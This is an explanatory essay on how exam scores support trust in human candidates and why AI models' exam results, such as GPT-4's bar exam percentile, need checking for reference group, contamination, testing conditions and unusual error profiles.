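# What human exam scores do and do not show about an AI model's reliability

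## How an exam score supports trust in a person

Exams written for people are now commonly used to test artificial intelligence (AI), mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and write text in reply to a request. Developers publish their models' results next to the scores of human candidates. *Position*, a paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) that argues against the practice, gives the American college entrance and law school admission tests as examples. Reports of models passing exams in law, medicine, business and wine service have followed. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay from the assessment company No More Marking, spells out the conclusion readers tend to draw: people who pass these exams become lawyers, doctors and sommeliers, so a model that passes must be capable of the same.

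An exam score is usually a fair reason to trust a human candidate, partly because of the exam itself and partly because of what everyone already knows about the people who take exams. Psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological measurement, makes it possible to distinguish these two reasons.

### Percentiles and pass marks

The simplest exam score is the number of items, or individual questions, answered correctly. That number means little on its own. A norm-referenced score shows where a test taker ranks within a reference group of people. A candidate at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group, but the same answers could earn a different percentile in a different group. Universities rely on such scores because they have fewer places than applicants.

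A licensing board wants to know whether a candidate knows enough to practise safely, regardless of how many others do, so it sets a cut score, the mark that separates passing from failing. *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), quotes the testing profession's rule that the cut score for a credential should depend on the knowledge and skills that acceptable work in the occupation requires.

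The exact pass mark is still a matter of judgement. In 2018 California required 1440 points out of 2000 on its bar exam, the test that law graduates take before they may practise. Delaware required 1450 and most states between 1330 and 1360, according to *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019). A candidate who scored 1400 would have failed in California but passed in most of the country. The head of California's state bar told legislators there was "no good answer" when they asked why the state's mark was 1440.

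### Setting a cut score by the Angoff method

Boards have procedures for choosing the pass mark. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the large American testing organisation ETS, lists eight, including the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff. According to Ricker's review of the method, a panel of judges pictures 100 candidates who would only just meet the standard. Working alone, each judge estimates how many of the 100 would answer each item correctly. Expressed as proportions, a judge's estimates add up to the score that the judge expects of a barely competent candidate. The cut score is the mean of the judges' totals.

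Suppose judges estimate what proportion of barely competent people would answer each of an exam's five items correctly, and their average estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 3.2, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. An AI model that misses only the 0.9 item still passes, even though the judges expected nine in ten barely competent people to get that item right.

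The judges' estimates give a rough idea of how unusual that pass is. Suppose 1,000 barely competent people sit the exam, each with the estimated chance of getting each item right, and that success on one item is independent of success on the others. About 10 of them would miss only the 0.9 item (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0096), and about 130 would miss only the 0.4 item (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1296).

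| How a barely competent person passes | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All five items right | 86 |
| Only the 0.4 item wrong | 130 |
| Only the 0.5 item wrong | 86 |
| Only the 0.6 item wrong | 58 |
| Only the 0.8 item wrong | 22 |
| Only the 0.9 item wrong | 10 |

About 390 people pass, and fewer than 3% of them do so in the way the machine does. Candidates well above the borderline would miss the easy item even more rarely. The machine's score is ordinary, but its error profile is very unusual. An error profile is which items a test taker gets wrong, how often and with what confidence, rather than how many. A board that looks only at totals will not notice the difference, and it seldom needs to with human candidates. The judges estimated what barely competent people would do and were not asked to consider machines.

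### Consistent scores and reliable workers

A passing score is of little use if the same candidate would pass one week and fail the next. Test theorists call the stability of scores "reliability". "Score consistency" is a clearer term, because people usually call a colleague or machine reliable when their work comes out right day after day.

Kane (2009), looking back on eight years as director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, explains how they measure it. The standard error is the amount by which one candidate's score would typically vary across comparable versions of the exam. The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among the candidates. In its usual form the consistency coefficient is

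1 − (standard error ÷ standard deviation)²

and it runs from 0 to 1. If scores spread with a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is 5, the coefficient is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Kane wants more than 0.8, and preferably more than 0.9, wherever a decision has serious consequences for the candidate. He puts the 200-item multiple-choice part of the bar exam at about 0.9 and the written part at about 0.7.

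A coefficient of 0.9 means that a second sitting would rank the same people in much the same order. It doesn't measure how often any of them is wrong. A candidate who gets 140 of 200 items right on every version of an exam has a perfectly consistent score but still gets three in ten wrong. Kane gives the example of a stopped watch, which is very consistent but right only twice a day. The coefficient also depends on the spread of scores among the human candidates, so it doesn't show that a model would give the same answers tomorrow.

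The pursuit of consistency has shaped how exams are scored, which matters for the five-item example. Most boards add a candidate's results together, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Kane defends this "compensatory" scoring because, if candidates had to pass every part separately, one harshly marked essay could deny a licence to someone who deserved it, and pass/fail decisions would become more erratic. This is a sensible trade-off for people, but it means a good total can hide a strange gap in what a candidate can do.

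### From answers to a decision

Consistent scores can still be poor evidence for the purpose at hand. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. A French exam score may be good evidence for placing pupils in classes but poor evidence for hiring a court interpreter. Messick added that a score depends on who is responding as well as on the items.

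Kane, in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, treats validity as a chain of inferences from a candidate's performance to a conclusion about readiness for practice, and tells boards to look for flaws in that chain. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. In a medical licensing exam, for example, a candidate might read a short description of a breathless patient and pick one drug from five.

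In scoring, the board turns a candidate's answers into a mark. This step is valid if the answer key is correct and she worked under the same conditions as everyone else.

Generalisation is the inference from the candidate's mark to her command of the whole subject. The exam contains a few hundred of the many thousands of items its writers could have chosen. No More Marking quotes the Harvard testing scholar Daniel Koretz, who points out that scores reflect only a small sample of behaviour. If she has seen the items before, her mark overstates her command of the subject. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, and his example is a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. Their scores are too high even though their answers have been marked correctly.

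Extrapolation is the step from a candidate's knowledge of the subject to her performance on the ward, where patients give muddled accounts and there is no list of five answers to choose from. The risk is what Messick calls construct underrepresentation, where the exam is too narrow and omits something the work demands. The last step is the decision. Even with an accurate forecast of her performance, the board must judge whether that performance is good enough to let her treat patients, given the harm her mistakes could do.

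The middle step in this chain is weaker than it looks, even for people. Kane describes a student who researches one legal issue very well and entirely misses the point on a related one. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a dependable way of grading medical students at the bedside. When two observers each watched the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no better than chance. Human competence is uneven too, and exams have many items partly to average out that unevenness.

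Kane also thinks that a low score is good evidence that someone is unready to practice, while a high score is much weaker evidence that they are ready. The tested competencies are necessary for good practice but not sufficient. A lawyer who does not know contract law will put clients at risk, but one who knows it may still be a poor negotiator. Kane adds that a score far above the passing mark does not necessarily go with better work.

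### Evidence that scores predict practice

Kane doubted that research could settle how well scores predict practice. There are hardly any agreed measures of good professional work. Candidates who fail never practise, so researchers cannot make the most important comparison, between the work of those who passed and those who failed. Medicine has come closest to an answer because hospitals record deaths, which researchers can compare with doctors' exam scores.

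*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) compared doctors' scores on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, one part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), with deaths in hospital among their patients. The study covered 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or congestive heart failure in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009, under 2,525 doctors who had trained outside the United States. After adjustment for the severity of the illness and for characteristics of the doctor and the hospital, each additional point was associated with 0.2% lower mortality (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 0.4%). A score one standard deviation higher, roughly 20 points, was associated with 4% lower mortality.

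A later, larger study by Norcini and others covered nearly 200,000 hospital stays and more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists (USMLE, 2023). Higher scores across the whole series of exams were again associated with fewer deaths, and also with shorter stays. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data with a statistical model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Across 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

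The effect is large enough to matter to a licensing board but too small to reveal much about an individual doctor. In the reanalysis, 2.7% of patients died. Lowering the odds of death by 6% would bring that to about 2.5%, or one or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Doctors accounted for around 5% of the variation in mortality and hospitals for around 12%. Having a doctor who trained abroad was associated with 17% lower odds of death, a larger difference than that associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exam score.

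Abulela and colleagues think their figure probably understates the true link, because doctors who failed the exams are missing from the data. But they had no data on years in practice or hospital staffing, the two newer studies share one set of records, and the reanalysis comes from inside the National Board of Medical Examiners, which keeps the exam's data. British evidence points in the same direction. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that weak results in two postgraduate exams, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians, predicted later sanctions for misconduct or poor practice.

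The evidence for lawyers is thinner. Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California from 1975 to 2016, of whom 2.7% had a public record of discipline. They had no access to individual exam scores, so they estimated them from proxies. Lower estimated scores were associated with more discipline and more disbarments, but the predictive power was modest and they make no causal claim. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared up to 48 US jurisdictions and found no relationship between the cut score and the number of complaints, charges or disciplinary actions. Both results can be right, since a comparison of whole jurisdictions may easily miss a difference between individuals. Discipline is also a doubtful measure of competence. Kane thinks it depends more on character than on the kind of knowledge that exams measure.

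Ratings by colleagues are a more direct measure, and they provide little support for the bar exam. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026), which explains the state's move towards licensing without a bar exam, cites a study in which supervisors, peers and judges rated about 500 new lawyers in Nevada. A bar score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. The article concludes that the exam does not predict effectiveness, which slightly overstates these results.

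None of these correlations shows that the knowledge tested in the exam itself saves patients or serves clients. Diligent, well-taught people may do well both on exams and at work, with the score reflecting little more than their diligence and teaching. This hardly matters to a licensing board, which can use the correlation whatever its cause, as long as the next candidate resembles the people in the study.

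A language model does not resemble human test takers. Messick wrote that whether a score keeps its meaning from one population to another is a perennial empirical question, and Sühr and colleagues raise it about language models. They compare giving a human test to a language model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that researchers must establish measurement invariance before interpreting human and model scores in the same way. Measurement invariance means that test takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, whichever group they belong to.

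### What examiners leave out

Examiners have only a day or two to test a candidate, so they focus on what they will learn most from. Kane explains that the writers of licensing exams pass over routine parts of the job, such as scheduling and record keeping, and concentrate on problems that are, in a phrase he borrows, "uncommon but harmful if missed". An item that every candidate gets right takes up time without helping examiners distinguish between candidates. So a bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can copy a client's name correctly, remember which side they represent or notice that a letter has a second page, because people who have finished law school can do these things.

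The candidate also brings years of training. Kane points out that teachers can set projects that take months, which would not fit in any exam, and that many teachers see a student's work over several years. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written exam cannot test counselling clients, investigating facts, researching novel issues or negotiating with adversaries. They see this as a reason to license lawyers by other routes. Medicine deals with the same gap by having new doctors work under supervision before they practise alone, so that a senior colleague can catch errors that no exam would have revealed.

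Integrity and conscientiousness are also hard to test with written questions. Boards only check a candidate's past for crimes or serious lies. Such a light check can be enough partly because a professional has something to lose. Of the 240,707 Californian lawyers in Anderson and Muller's data, only 1,877 had been disbarred and another 1,150 had resigned with charges pending. But a lawyer who is careless with a client's case still risks losing income, reputation and career, which is a reason to check the work again when no examiner is looking.

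*Testing Basics*, a brief on the bar exam, treats a pass as a sign that someone has reached a minimum threshold of knowledge and skill, which is not enough by itself to show that they are ready to practise. The board relies on the rest of the applicant's file to judge that. News that a model has passed the same exam provides only a score, without the other evidence in an applicant's file.

### Four assumptions behind reading a model's score like a person's

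Trusting a model's total exam score assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for the model as for people, so that success on the hard items implies success on the easy ones. One wrong answer from the machine in the Angoff example is enough to show that this assumption fails for it.

Leaving routine skills out of an exam makes sense only if test takers can perform them reliably. A lawyer who can work out a filing deadline today can also do it next month, or when a client words the question badly. Legal work consists largely of such tasks, so someone who got them right only most of the time would be a poor colleague, however well they scored on the difficult questions.

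A less obvious assumption is that people can tell when they don't know something. Kane expects new lawyers to recognise an issue they can't handle, and then to research it or refer the client to a colleague with the right expertise. Multiple-choice exams reveal little about this ability, because a lucky guess earns the same mark as a known answer.

The last assumption is that exam performance carries over to work. Norcini and colleagues' 4% estimate of how exam scores relate to patient care is for doctors who had all been through medical school and were treating patients in hospitals. For a model, somebody has to measure that relationship separately, with the model doing the work.

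## Checking what a reported score means

It makes sense to check that a model's score is sound before drawing conclusions from it. A result such as "90th percentile on the bar exam" depends on decisions about which people to compare the model with, which questions to use, how to present them to the model and who should mark the essays. The best-documented case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Newer models overtook it long ago, but other researchers have examined almost every decision behind its bar exam result.

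OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half come from six essays and two longer written tasks based on a file of legal documents. GPT-4 scored 298 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. The states that use the exam set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them.

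### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI cited score distributions for the other exams it reported, but gave no source for the bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The most likely source, according to *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024), is a footnote in an early draft by the researchers who ran the exam for OpenAI. The footnote mentions a percentile chart "generally available online". The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

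February bar exam scores are a poor baseline for judging a model. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Compared with July test takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July nearly a quarter of candidates are repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated how first-time takers score. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to match, which makes the average total 287.6. For the spread, he used New York's pass mark and the share of first-timers who fall below it:

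standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the mean on a normal, bell-shaped curve. It is negative when most people pass. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers. On the written half alone, it was at the 42nd percentile.

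To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed the 31% of first-timers who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of all first-timers, 62% scored below GPT-4. Subtracting the 31% who were removed leaves 31% who passed with a lower score than GPT-4. Since 69% passed, GPT-4 is at the 45th percentile of those who passed (31 ÷ 69). His abstract says 48th, which is the figure for a score of 300. On the written half, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

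His estimates show how much the percentile for one score depends on the reference group:

| Total score | February takers (Illinois) | July takers (Illinois) | First-time takers | People who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58 | 37 | 31 | 0 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 330 | 99 | 96 | 88 | 83 |
| 370 | over 99 | over 99 | 99 | 99 |

All four columns are correct answers to different questions. According to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez told a New York audience that the fairest comparison was with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the point was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Even people who passed were new graduates when they took the exam, and they may write much better after ten years in practice.

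He also pointed out that candidates gain nothing by scoring above the pass mark. Someone who must run a seven-minute mile to join the army may not train to run it in six. So a percentile on a pass/fail exam compares the model with people who had good reason to stop studying once they expected to pass. This probably makes the model look better than it would on a university entrance exam, where every point counts.

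The original figure is still repeated despite the correction. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) states that leading models pass the bar exam "near the 90th percentile of human candidates".

### Who marked the essays

Martínez also checked the score of 298 itself. For the multiple-choice half, he ran the official questions 50 times with different settings and got an average of 75.6% correct, close to the 75.7% in the original study.

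He had more doubts about the written half. For *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), two of its authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. Nobody outside the examining boards knows what marks those answers received. Official graders are trained, work from a detailed point sheet, and mark 30 practice essays blind to check that they agree with one another. The two authors had no point sheet or training, and at first they knew whose work they were marking. They had also given GPT-4 each question one part at a time, because this produced fuller answers.

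Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking process. They say they marked conservatively, and other lawyers who saw samples gave the same marks or higher. They also published all the answers. Their main conclusion, that GPT-4 passed, is safe because the written score would have to be 28 points too high, out of 140, before it dropped to the usual pass mark of 270. The percentile is much more sensitive to marking errors. Martínez estimates that an error of only 9 points would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half. It is still reasonable to say that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but not that it beat 90% of aspiring lawyers.

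### Questions the model has seen before

A score can also be too high because the model's training text included exam items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

The clearest early evidence came from programming. Codeforces, a website that runs coding competitions, has years of problems with known publication dates, and GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in a 2023 AI Snake Oil article, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Easy problems don't become much harder in a week, so memory is the best explanation. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title,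 it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

OpenAI checked its exams for contamination by taking three random 50-character stretches from each question and searching the training text for an exact match. It found no matches for the bar exam, but found matches for 47% of the questions in AP World History, an exam that American high-school students take for college credit. OpenAI then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method brittle because it would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed.

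They accept that the bar exam was probably an exception, and the dates partly support this. The written questions came from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training text ended. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, in a practice paper that the examiners sell, so the reader has to rely on OpenAI's search of the training text for those.

In medicine, contamination seems to add only a little to a score. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on medical benchmarks, which are public sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the matching question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. If a quarter of an exam is familiar in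 this way, the total score is only about two points higher than it would be without those questions (0.25 × 7.4 = 1.85). The models gave most of their correct answers on questions they could not reconstruct.

The test is an indirect measure of memorization, because a model may guess a question from unusual answer options and may fail to reproduce other questions it has seen. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, in which case some of the 7.4 points are not due to memorization.

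The surest remedy is to use questions that nobody had published when training ended. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026) reports that for the First Proof test of June 2026, ten researchers each supplied a mathematical problem they had solved but not yet published, and anonymous experts marked the answers. National exams also provide new questions every year. South Korean students sat their university entrance exam on 19 November 2026, and the next day Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported giving the papers to three chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right.

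Scores on licensing exams also show no sudden drop like GPT-4's on Codeforces. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gave three freely downloadable models the Japanese medical licensing exam, which is worth about 500 points. They scored 474 to 478 on the 2025 exam and 475 to 481 on the 2026 exam. Any benefit these models get from old exams therefore carries over to new ones.

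A model's exam performance may not carry over to work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's tasks. Using a new exam can rule out memorised answers, but a model trained on thousands of past exams has still learned the style of the questions well.

### The conditions of the exam

The people testing a model choose their own rules, whereas human candidates all take an exam under the same published ones. Those choices can change the model's score as much as switching to a new model would.

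Tools are the most obvious difference. In the Korean test, Claude wrote a short computer program to check two probability questions by listing every possible case, which no student could do. Web search matters even more, because it can let a model look up the answers even to a new exam. Korea's exam authority had already published the answer key when Jung marked the results, and Jung warns that tool use was not standardised. A score with tools is good evidence about a model at work if it will have the same tools there, but poor evidence otherwise.

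The wording of the request, or prompt, can change a model's score substantially. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. With a prompt that described the exam and included worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

A report of a score should also state how many attempts the model had. OpenAI allowed GPT-4 ten attempts at each Codeforces problem. A model that solves a problem three times in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97). The extra attempts are useful if somebody can recognise the right answer when it appears, but a client who gets only the first answer has a 30% chance of getting a correct one.

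A reported score also depends on which model took the exam and on its settings. In the Korean test, the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of 46 mathematics questions right, while the paid version of Claude got them all. GLM-5.1, one of the models that took the Japanese exam, scored 481 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and 456 when it did not. OpenAI used two versions of GPT-4 for the same exams, an unfinished one for the written answers and a later one for the multiple-choice questions. Someone who reads about a score and then opens a free chatbot may be using a very different model or different settings.

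Testers also leave out questions, often because the questions contain pictures. Jung left out the listening part of the English exam. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) tested models on the Korean medical licensing exam without some of its items, in part because images were missing, and applied the official pass percentages to the rest. Using those percentages is reasonable if the missing items are much like the others. But suppose a model gets 72 of 80 readable questions right and the testers leave out 20 with images. Its reported score is 90%, while a candidate who got the same 72 right and left those 20 blank would get 72%.

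The answer options in a multiple-choice question help the test-taker. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them and asked for written answers, the average score across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options, and people would presumably do worse without the options too.

Scores for written answers depend on who marks them. Many researchers now use a second model as the marker because it is cheap. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, argues that human examiners remain indispensable where marks depend on the quality of the argument. A test by the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), shows that good practice can be simple. The newspaper gave eight models that year's gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Every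 model got the same prompt and one attempt, and two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. The newspaper also disclosed that it had used another province's geography paper and had pieced the questions together from copies circulating online.

### Percentiles near the top of the scale

In the gaokao test, the two best models scored 708 out of 750. Guangdong province withholds the exact results of candidates who score that high, so nobody can say precisely where the models would have ranked. Rankings can be just as hard to reconstruct elsewhere. In Spain, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) had to estimate models' places in the exam for trainee doctors from summaries in the trade press.

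Even with complete data, percentiles separate test-takers badly at the top of the scale, though they work well in the middle, where there are many people. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in AP Biology in 2023, but OpenAI's chart showed it at the 85th percentile because 15% of students had the same mark. On the bar exam, a score of 370 is at about the 99th percentile in every reference group Martínez used, so the choice of group, which changed GPT-4's percentile so much, would hardly matter for a model with that score.

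Leading models now often score in this range. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. On a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested got 94.7% right, compared with 87% for human experts. The four leading models scored too close together for the test to separate them.

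The share of wrong answers is more informative than the percentile. A model that improves from 95% to 99% correct makes a fifth as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to a hospital, even if both scores are at the 99th percentile. A perfect score doesn't mean that a model's error rate is zero. A model with a 4% chance of error on every question would still get all 74 Korean questions right about one time in twenty (0.96⁷⁴ = 0.05), so Claude's perfect score is compatible, if only just, with one mistake in every 25 similar questions.

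The US medical questions also produced an exact tie between Qwen 3.7 Plus, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which each got 1,205 of 1,273 right. Even a sound, uncontaminated score doesn't show which questions a model missed. The two models may have missed the same 68 questions or two entirely different sets, and the mistakes may have been about rare syndromes or about things that every medical student knows.

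## Comparing which questions are hard for people and for models

When a doctor scores 90% on an exam, her colleagues can guess fairly well which questions she missed, because they are mostly ones that other doctors also get wrong. People tend to make the same guess about a model, but it is reliable only if roughly the same questions are hard for people and models. Researchers can check this by comparing how often people and models get each question wrong.

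An item's difficulty is how often a given group gets it wrong, so the same item can differ in difficulty for people and models. Some researchers instead report how often the group gets it right, which psychometricians call facility. The correlation between human and model results is the same with either measure.

### From one total to a pattern of answers

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

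P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a candidate's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between them. A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. A candidate with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on an item of difficulty −1, a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. Stronger candidates have better chances on every item, but the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

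Because that order is fixed, one total can summarize a whole pattern of answers. Suppose an exam has two items, with difficulties of −1 and 1, and a candidate gets exactly one right. Under the formula, it is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to be the easy item as the hard one. Ability cancels out of this calculation, so the odds are the same for strong and weak candidates. Once the examiner knows the total, knowing which item the candidate got right therefore adds nothing to an estimate of ability.

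The same is true of an exam with 200 items. In the formula for the probability of a complete set of answers, ability multiplies only the number of correct answers, so the total contains all the information about ability that is in the answers. The examiner can also infer from the total that most of the mistakes were probably on the hard items.

All this assumes that exam boards' estimates of question difficulty, which are based on people's answers, are right for the candidate. As Sühr and colleagues warn, they may be wrong for a model. If so, the model's total score may no longer indicate which questions it got right.

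### Measuring how unusual a set of answers is

The tidiest possible result is a Guttman pattern, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, in which a test taker gets every item right up to some level of difficulty and every harder item wrong. Few people produce a perfect one, because they make slips and lucky guesses. Person fit is how closely one test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches what the model of human responses predicts.

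To calculate G, a simple person-fit statistic, we rank the items from easiest to hardest for a reference group and pair each item the candidate got wrong with each item they got right. G is the number of pairs in which the wrong answer was on the easier item. Dividing G by the total number of pairs gives G*, which runs from 0 for a Guttman pattern to 1 for its exact reverse.

On the five-item exam used earlier to explain the Angoff method, test-takers who each get four items right can have different values of G*. A candidate who misses only the hardest item has a G* of 0. One who misses only the middle item has four pairs to compare, and the wrong answer is on the easier item in two of them, so G* is 0.5. The AI model that missed only the easiest item has a G* of 1.

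In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) used G, G* and two related statistics to look for students who let a chatbot answer their test. They had results from 931 high-school students on a 22-item chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people on the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. They gave both exams to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 times each, and mixed each chatbot's 20 sets of answers with 380 from people. On both exams and all four statistics, every chatbot's answers were significantly further from the expected pattern than the human answers were.

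Some of the p-values are as small as one in ten trillion, but they exaggerate the evidence. The statistical test treats each chatbot's 20 runs as 20 independent candidates, although they are more like one candidate taking the same exam 20 times. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (runs − 1) × the correlation between them. If that correlation is 0.8, 20 runs provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent candidates (20 ÷ 16.2). So there is good evidence that these three models had unusual error profiles on these two exams, but much less evidence about chatbots in general. The three models also differed significantly from one another.

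The result also depends on the mix of test takers. When chatbots made up a quarter of the test takers instead of a twentieth, most of the differences were no longer significant, because the chatbots' answers had changed what counted as normal. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) estimated the difficulty of medical questions from models' answers, and by that standard, strong models mostly had normal answer patterns while weak ones often did not. A report that a model's answers "fit" is therefore of little use unless readers know whose answers set the difficulties.

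### A chemistry test with similar averages

Person fit gives one number for a whole set of answers, so it doesn't identify the items responsible for a poor fit. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) looks for those items in the same chemistry test. The study used the three older chatbots and their successors (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), ran each one 20 times and pooled the answers.

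The students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%. Anyone comparing only these totals would conclude that the two groups were about equally good at chemistry. The results for single items look very different:

| Item | What it required | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting diagrams of solutions | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | Interpreting diagrams of solutions | 97% | 67% |
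| 15 | Noticing a condition implied by the wording | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | Tracking a concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of mass to a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| All 22 | | 71% | 76% |

Across all 22 items, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' results, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean that the chatbots' results rose and fell exactly in step with the students', and 0 would mean that the students' results didn't help predict the chatbots'. Both groups scored above 90% on items 8, 9 and 10, but items like 6 and 17 offset these. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.48 to 0.36, so a longer test of the same kind might well show a modest positive correlation.

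An item shows differential item functioning when two groups with equal overall scores have different chances of getting it right. The comparison uses groups with equal scores because a group that knew more chemistry would do better on nearly every item, so a gap on one item does not by itself mean that the item works differently for chatbots. Test developers normally look for differential item functioning to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem in complicated English that pupils get wrong because they are still learning the language, even though they know the mathematics.

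To test item 17, the researchers first set it aside and scored everyone on the other 21 items. They then compared students and chatbots with the same score on those 21. Instead of doing this separately for every possible score, they fitted one equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and "group" is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If only chemistry ability mattered, β₂ and β₃ would both be zero. A β₂ above zero means that chatbots do better on the item than students with the same score, and β₃ measures how that advantage changes as scores rise. The researchers flagged an item when the group terms were statistically significant and improved the equation's fit by at least a set amount.

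They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items. Four favoured the chatbots, including item 17, and six favoured the students, including items 6 and 7. As a check, they reran the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, so that any flag would be a false alarm. Item 5 was flagged too often in these trials to be trusted, which leaves nine flagged items. On the entrance exam, the method flagged 10 of 40 items and raised no false alarms.

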